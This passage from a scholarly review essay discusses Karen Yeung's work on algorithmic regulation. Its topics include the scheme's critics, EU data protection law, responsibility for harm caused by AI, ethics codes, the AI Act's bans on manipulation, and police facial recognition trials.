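Bellanova and de Goede (2022) presented a harder case for the scheme in *The algorithmic regulation of security*. They examined transatlantic agreements on passenger records and the Terrorism Financing Tracking Program, which uses data from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. These systems "flag" people as possible risks. A flagged traveller may have to answer questions while others walk past, which is inconvenient and worrying but not officially a punishment. Bellanova and de Goede place the flag between Yeung's two options, a recommendation and an automatic sanction.

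Part of the difficulty is that the person who receives a recommendation isn't always the person it affects. Google Maps recommends a route to the driver, who decides whether to take it and lives with the result. When a security system flags a traveller, it advises an officer, but the traveller bears the consequences. The flag is an ordinary recommendation to the officer but feels more like a penalty to the traveller, who may never learn what caused it. It would therefore help to record who receives the advice as well as whether the system gives any.

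Bellanova and de Goede also questioned the requirement that a goal be set in advance. Security agencies pursue "security", but what this involves may be uncertain at the start and may change as they find new uses for the data. Defenders of the definition could reply that preventing terrorism is a goal, and Orrù accepts it as one, while calling it broad and vague. But if any goal that vague is enough, the requirement excludes much less than it first appears to.

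The study also looked at how officials had built legal protections into these systems. Security agencies got quick access to commercial data without a judge's approval each time. People could formally seek redress, but in practice they found it very hard to contest anything, because the protections had come to deal mainly with data security.

### Maps that decide nothing

Johns and Compton (2022), in *Data jurisdictions and rival regimes of algorithmic regulation*, studied two systems that are even further from Yeung's definition. Haze Gazer and CycloMon are United Nations platforms that map smoke haze and cyclones as they develop. They help people see a danger and respond to it, but they do not recommend or carry out a response, so they are not algorithmic regulation under Yeung's definition. Ulbricht and Yeung suggest calling them "algorithmic surveillance".

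The maps still involve much judgement. Someone has to choose the data, combine them and decide how to display them, and these choices affect what users believe about the danger. Johns and Compton argue that disputed values can spread this way through everyday use, without anyone making a case for them. The platforms also combine data from commercial, scientific and humanitarian sources, which have different standards for proper use. This makes it less clear who is responsible, partly because people tend not to scrutinise data that a company has volunteered for a good cause.

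This objection seems weaker than the one about flags. A definition has to leave something out, and it is reasonable to omit a weather map that regulates nobody. But the boundary is less firm than it looks. If a relief agency always sent help to the areas that appeared darkest on the map, the map would in effect determine where help went, even though its designers had built no recommendation into it.

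### Ulbricht and Yeung's reply

The studies by Eyert and colleagues, Bellanova and de Goede, and Johns and Compton belong to a special issue of *Regulation & Governance* that Ulbricht and Yeung edited. The two had discovered their shared interest in algorithmic regulation at a four-day retreat in October 2017, and they assessed the results in a 2021 introduction. Yeung was judging her own idea and Ulbricht had helped write one of the studies, but they still conceded a lot.

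Ulbricht and Yeung's largest concession is that Yeung had built her concept around decisions without explaining what a decision is. They also accept that the security systems and the UN maps cast doubt on the idea of a clear goal set in advance, and that flags might count as sanctions because of their effects, whatever the officials intend. They admit that the concept largely takes data for granted, and compare data to the raw materials of a factory. The concept describes what happens inside the factory, but covers little about who gathered the materials or how they got there.

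Their defence is that Yeung offered a "skeleton" that others could flesh out for the cases they knew. It directs attention to what a system's designers intended, and so to how the results differ from those intentions. It also gives lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists a common starting point.

This is a fair defence of a modest claim. The three stages did help researchers break down and compare complicated systems, but they weren't enough to explain the findings. Bellanova and de Goede had to add a theory of infrastructure, Johns and Compton added the idea of data jurisdictions, and Eyert and colleagues drew on research on quantification. These researchers seem to have found the three stages more useful than the eight forms. Gritsenko and Wood likewise cite Yeung's distinction between reactive and pre-emptive systems but organise their study by types of government. They compared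 the policing of speeding, the control of disinformation and the sharing economy, and found that algorithms made coordination more efficient in all three but left the people in charge with less discretion.

### Regulating the algorithms themselves

"Algorithmic regulation" can also mean the regulation of algorithms. Ulbricht and Yeung welcome this ambiguity, because a society that lets algorithms regulate people also has to ask who regulates those algorithms. Yeung's article was mostly about regulation by algorithm, but her colleagues were discussing the regulation of algorithms before it was published. In early July 2017 TELOS held a workshop with the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation at the London School of Economics. The Centre published the papers that September as *Algorithmic regulation*.

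In the opening paper, Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken of the LSE argued that regulation by algorithm requires regulation of the algorithm, because no algorithm is neutral. They also saw a possible benefit for public regulators. Judging hospitals by a few indicators encourages them to manipulate those indicators, and a system that draws on far more information is harder to fool. But an inspector who cannot understand how the system reached its conclusion may miss what matters. They added that work by Alex Griffiths and colleagues had found it difficult to assess complex organisations in this way.

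Lee Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, asked whether EU data protection law could regulate algorithms effectively. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to apply from May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bygrave's "hunch" was that Article 22 would add little to the law's power over algorithms. The right has several conditions, and it doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, people could still demand that a human review the decision, but he thought the effect might be negligible if they seldom did so. He also expected trouble with systems so complex that even the companies running them could not explain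 them.

The word "solely" limits the article further, so that it is aimed at the four automatic forms in Yeung's scheme. Systems that only advise are harder to bring within it, including hypernudges and airport flags that an officer really does check. Having an officer there may not help the traveller much. In the special issue, Reuben Binns warned that putting a human into the process does not by itself ensure individual justice.

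At the workshop Bygrave also challenged Yeung's description of European data protection law as "rights-based", and their discussion led her to write a paper concluding that the description was partly true. People have rights they can enforce in court, but few will sue a giant company over their data, so in practice the law depends much more on public authorities that investigate and fine. She called the regime "something of a cocktail" because it combines commands backed by penalties, private rights, and a new duty to build data protection into the design of information systems. She recognised this duty as the regulation by design she had been writing about since 2008.

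Yeung then asked what these rules are for, since they mostly govern how organisations handle data and specify little about the outcomes to avoid. She suggested comparing them with environmental law. Each use of personal data may look harmless, as a little smoke from one chimney does, but their accumulation can damage the conditions that democracy and individual freedom depend on. This fits her earlier doubts about notice and consent, because one person's agreement does not settle what happens to something everyone shares. It also explains why the rules inspire so little loyalty. Most people can see why an accused person should hear the charges against him, but the reason for limiting how long a shop keeps its records is much less obvious.

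Yeung and Lodge later edited a book, also called *Algorithmic Regulation*, which Oxford University Press published in 2019. In her chapter, "Why worry about decision-making by machine?", Yeung discusses the reasons for concern about automated decisions, which she also addressed in her later work on human rights.

She returned to data protection in an article with Bygrave for the special issue. They argued that the GDPR was innovative and had a good deal of "future-proofing" built in against new technology. This is more hopeful than Bygrave's 2017 paper, although that paper dealt with one article of the GDPR rather than the whole regime. Raphaël Gellert was less confident in the same issue. He argued that data protection law misses much of what is distinctive about machine learning, because the law was designed to control the communication of existing information, whereas machine learning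 produces new information.

Eleni Kosta found a similar mismatch in human rights law. To bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, a person generally has to show that she is a victim of the violation, but someone whom a security agency has secretly sorted into a risk group by algorithm may have no way of finding out.

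## Human rights, responsibility and AI law: Yeung's advisory work from Birmingham

Yeung's post at the University of Birmingham spans the law school and the School of Computer Science. In 2018, her first year there, she joined two official bodies considering how Europe should govern AI: the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, and a committee of 13 experts at the Council of Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and all its member states have signed the European Convention on Human Rights.

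The Council of Europe committee decided in March 2018 to study who should be held responsible for harm caused by AI, and made Yeung its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Her draft, *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)* (Yeung, 2018), is dated 9 November 2018. The final version, *Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019), came out in September 2019, with the usual disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Council's official policy.

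### From the driver to the people on her route

The study reuses much of Yeung's earlier work. She cites the hypernudge article when she discusses personalised choices, although these passages don't use the word "hypernudge". She also keeps the fixed goal from her account of algorithmic regulation, and adds that a system can set its own sub-goals.

Yeung also returns to navigation software, but now considers people other than the driver. If the software sends heavy traffic down a residential street, the residents get the noise, fumes and congestion without having been consulted. This is a better objection to navigation software than any in the hypernudge article, because it holds even if every driver is delighted with her route.

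The final version adds a collective action problem that the draft had not listed separately. For example, a misleading political message may persuade someone to vote for a candidate she would otherwise have rejected. She is unlikely to go to the trouble of complaining, yet the same message sent to millions of people could damage an election.

Yeung sorts the threats to individuals by the Convention rights they affect. A court may use a risk score to decide whether to keep someone in custody, and that person may have no way to challenge it, which threatens their right to a fair trial. Filters that can't recognise irony remove lawful speech. Companies combine mundane data to infer intimate facts about people, and systems trained on biased data repeat the bias.

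Other threats are to shared values. In a shop, every customer sees the same price, but an online retailer can estimate the most each customer would pay and charge that amount. This may break no equality law, but Yeung thinks it could weaken social solidarity if it became normal. She also extends her earlier complaint about nudging to whole populations, objecting that profiling treats people as objects to sort and score, without giving them reasons.

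Yeung doubts that human rights law can cope with these problems. People often don't know that a system has assessed them, and those who do may have lost too little to make a claim worthwhile. The law also deals mainly with individual rights, but some of the damage is to what she calls the "socio-technical foundations" of moral and democratic community. This is the least definite part of the study. Personalised pricing might weaken solidarity, for example, but Yeung does not show that it has done so anywhere.

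### Who answers for a machine

The study distinguishes historic responsibility, which is answering for past harm, from prospective responsibility, which is a duty to prevent future harm. Yeung argues that societies need both. A company that has followed every safety procedure may still owe something to the person its product injures.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines leave a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that a machine that keeps learning after its release may act in ways its makers could neither predict nor control, so it would be unjust to blame them. Yeung replies that Matthias relies on one theory of morality, in which responsibility depends only on what the person held responsible chose and controlled. The law also takes account of the victim's interest in being safe, and it generally requires no proof of fault for violations of rights.

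Her example is the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam, which Facebook removed in 2016 for breaking its rules on nudity. She argues that where national law obliges companies to respect freedom of expression, Facebook would be responsible for violating it even if an algorithm had removed the picture and no engineer had foreseen this.

The example shows that lack of control need not be an excuse, but it makes "strict" responsibility look simpler than it is. Freedom of expression has lawful limits, so a court would first have to decide whether the removal was justified, which could be the only point in dispute.

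Yeung compares four models for physical injury and property damage, using Anglo-American law as her guide. She tests two of them on a 2018 crash in which an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle with shopping bags on its handlebars. According to the study, the software mistook her for a vehicle that would get out of the way, and gave control back to the human driver too late. The table shows the same test for the other two models.

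| Model | What someone has to prove | The Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The defendant chose the harmful act and knew the relevant facts | Would cover a person who used the car as a weapon, but not engineers who made a mistake |
| Negligence | The defendant took too little care against a foreseeable harm | Depends on how the court describes the risk |
| Strict liability | A defect in the defendant's product caused the harm | Depends on what counts as a defect |
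| Compulsory insurance | The technology caused the harm | The insurer or a common fund pays, whoever was at fault |

Under negligence, the developers could hardly have foreseen that the car would mistake this particular bicycle for a vehicle, but they could easily have foreseen that it would misclassify some oddly shaped object and kill someone. Strict liability raises a similar difficulty. The software did what its designers intended, so in one sense it had no defect, but a car that can't recognise a pedestrian is not fit for the road.

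Yeung doesn't recommend any one model. Each strikes a different balance between the freedom of people who make things and the safety of everyone else, and she thinks that balance should be settled through democratic politics. This fits her view that private companies should not decide such questions, but it gives a government little help in choosing a model.

Another difficulty is the "many hands" problem. Designers, data labellers, operators and users all contribute to an AI system, and a software update can change how it behaves after the sale. Yeung thinks philosophers have overstated this problem. Courts have long had rules for cases with several defendants, and a victim can often get compensation before the companies agree how to divide the costs.

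Yeung is more worried about the people who supervise machines. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls these people "moral crumple zones" when they take the blame for a system they only partly control. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck it had failed to detect. Investigators found no defect in the autopilot and concluded that the driver had relied on it too much. Tesla had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. This complicates Yeung's distinction between systems that act and systems that recommend, because the person with the final say may have little real chance to use it.

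For interacting algorithms, such as those behind the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, she has no solution to offer beyond more research.

Yeung directs the study's demands mainly at governments, because the Convention obliges them to protect people from companies as well as from their own officials. She wants them to act before violations occur, since AI can spread a wrong very quickly. She calls for public participation in setting standards, and for well-funded independent authorities that can investigate systems and punish those who break the rules. She also asks governments to consider letting people complain collectively.

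She also sees promise in building protection for rights into software, for example through techniques that detect bias or explain a decision, provided that outsiders help set the standards and check that they work. This is regulation by design, which she had criticised in the case of the speed hump.

### The quarrel over ethics codes

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, many technology companies published ethical principles. Yeung welcomes these codes but thinks nobody can rely on them. Usually no outside body checks whether a company keeps its promises or can punish it for breaking them, and the public has no organised part in writing the rules. The codes also set out what staff should do but do not specify who is responsible when something goes wrong. Critics had begun to call this "ethics washing".

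Codes have serious defenders, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on both expert bodies with Yeung. He has argued that ethics also concerns what organisations should do beyond what the law requires. A company can obey every law and still treat people badly. It can also revise a code much faster than a parliament can pass a statute.

These are good reasons to have codes, but Yeung's objection is to relying on them where people need legal protection. She quotes David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who thought codes could complement human rights commitments but not replace them. However, few people sue to enforce their legal rights, as Yeung recognised in her work on data protection, so her proposal relies heavily on the independent authorities.

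The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The group then published recommendations on policy and investment, followed by a checklist for developers. The guidelines called for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, but dealt mainly with ethics and robustness, and were voluntary. Yeung's point about enforcement therefore applies to them too, although they came from a public process rather than a company's own staff.

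Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly described the guidelines as ethics washing. Yeung cites him in the study when reporting that charge against industry codes, but she also uses the group's definitions of different kinds of human oversight. In 2020 she and two Birmingham colleagues, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, published a chapter on governing AI through human rights-centred design, deliberation and oversight, with the subtitle "An End to Ethics Washing".

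### A treaty on AI

The Council of Europe was concerned about manipulation by algorithms before Yeung finished her study. In February 2019 its member states adopted the *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the Manipulative Capabilities* (2019), which treats algorithms' ability to manipulate people as a possible danger to democracy as well as to human rights. On 11 September 2019 the ministers set up a committee to consider a legal framework for AI. The Council of Europe announced Yeung's final study on 9 October, in *Focus on responsible AI* (2019). The final study is therefore unlikely to have prompted the ministers' decision, though her draft had been public since the previous year.

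The new committee's report, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2021), completed in December 2020, discusses some of the same issues. It warns that opaque systems with many contributors make it harder to find out who is responsible. It also criticises systems that choose content to keep people on a platform for as long as possible, the case that troubled Yeung most in the hypernudge article. An earlier draft from the Council of Europe noted that most existing AI frameworks were ethical and unenforceable, and proposed binding law where needed. Many people held that view by then, so its appearance in the draft does not show that it came from Yeung. There is firmer evidence of a smaller influence. IGF's *Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019), a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, used her study as background and took up its models of responsibility.

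The process led to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks in some other way. That is a large gap from Yeung's point of view, because she worried most about the power of private companies.

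### The AI Act and the hypernudge

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. Article 5 has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but the ban covers only systems that meet several conditions, and most hypernudges would fail at least one.

The system must use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A search ranking is in plain view, so it is rarely subliminal. Whether it is manipulative depends on how one resolves the old disagreement between Yeung and Sunstein. Yeung thinks exploiting people's inattention can be enough. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

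The technique must also have the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company intended it. Informed decision-making is close to Yeung's ideal of autonomous choice.

People must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which would be hard to prove for most hypernudges. In the Facebook emotion experiment, for example, nobody could say which users would have written something different.

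The last condition is that the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act differs most from Yeung on this point, since she holds that deceiving someone wrongs them even if they come to no harm. The Facebook experiment would probably escape the ban because of this condition. A feed that keeps people scrolling might be banned if regulators could show that it seriously damaged users' health or finances.

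A second ban, which also requires significant harm, covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could protect a child or someone in debt. But compulsion is not on the list, so it is unclear whether the ban would help a user like Yeung's compulsive gambler.

### Managing risks to rights

Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, criticise the Act as a whole, warning that it "may deliver far less than it promises" for fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, is more favourable and considers fundamental rights central to the Act's system for governing risk.

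The disagreement is partly about whether rights belong in such a system. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI, such as software for sorting job applicants, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the title of a 2026 chapter, Yeung asks whether risks to rights can be "managed" alongside risks to health and safety. Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, reports a similar doubt from the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, who argue that the EU uses the language of rights to manage risks.

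Yeung's 2019 study suggests why this matters. Engineers can reduce the chance of brake failure to a level that society accepts, but a hiring system that unlawfully rejects one applicant in ten thousand because of her race has still violated her rights, and the low rate is no defence. Regulators still have to estimate where violations are likely in order to prevent them, and the study recommended impact assessments. Risk management seems useful for finding problems in advance, as long as nobody treats an "acceptable" risk score as permission to violate rights.

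According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft technical standard for Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights together, and includes methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". But many of the people who would have to apply such methods do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically, according to a 2025 report by the EU's rights agency, FRA, based on interviews with providers, users and experts.

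A 2026 amendment gives them longer to learn by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for some systems to August 2028. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European non-profit law centre, calls this a delay to "much-needed protection" and expects some companies to rush systems that break the rules to market before the deadline.

### Facial recognition on the street

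Much of Yeung's recent work is about the state's use of AI, including "citizen scoring" by public bodies and software that helps criminal justice authorities assess people. Her most direct intervention in British policy concerns live facial recognition, in which police cameras scan the faces of passers-by, software compares them with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it matches, much as with the airport flags.

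In the 2024 article *The use of live FRT by British police*, Yeung supported a House of Lords committee's warning that police use of live facial recognition lacked a clear legal foundation, and called the UK an outlier among democracies. The EU's AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with listed exceptions.

In *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, Yeung and Li (2025) compared police trials of facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. Street trials can show how a system performs outside the laboratory, but they also expose people to it who never agreed to take part. Yeung and her co-author, Wenlong Li of Zhejiang University, called for clear principles to govern such tests. According to Computer Weekly, they found that the trials had not taken account of the systems' wider social effects or produced clear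 evidence that the technology helped the police. In the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, Yeung said there was "huge capacity for misuse and overreach".

The police have a stronger case now than they had in 2020. In Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the Metropolitan Police credit facial recognition with helping to arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, including suspects in violent and sexual crimes. That is a real benefit if officers would not have found these people otherwise. A count of arrests can't establish this, but a trial comparing similar areas with and without the cameras could.

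Police also scan very large numbers of people. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) cites figures from Essex, where police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about every 19,000 scans. For London, it gives 1.7 million scans and 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. That is far fewer arrests a month than the Metropolitan Police's total implies, so the two counts may not cover the same operations. In May 2026, the force used the cameras at a protest for the first time.
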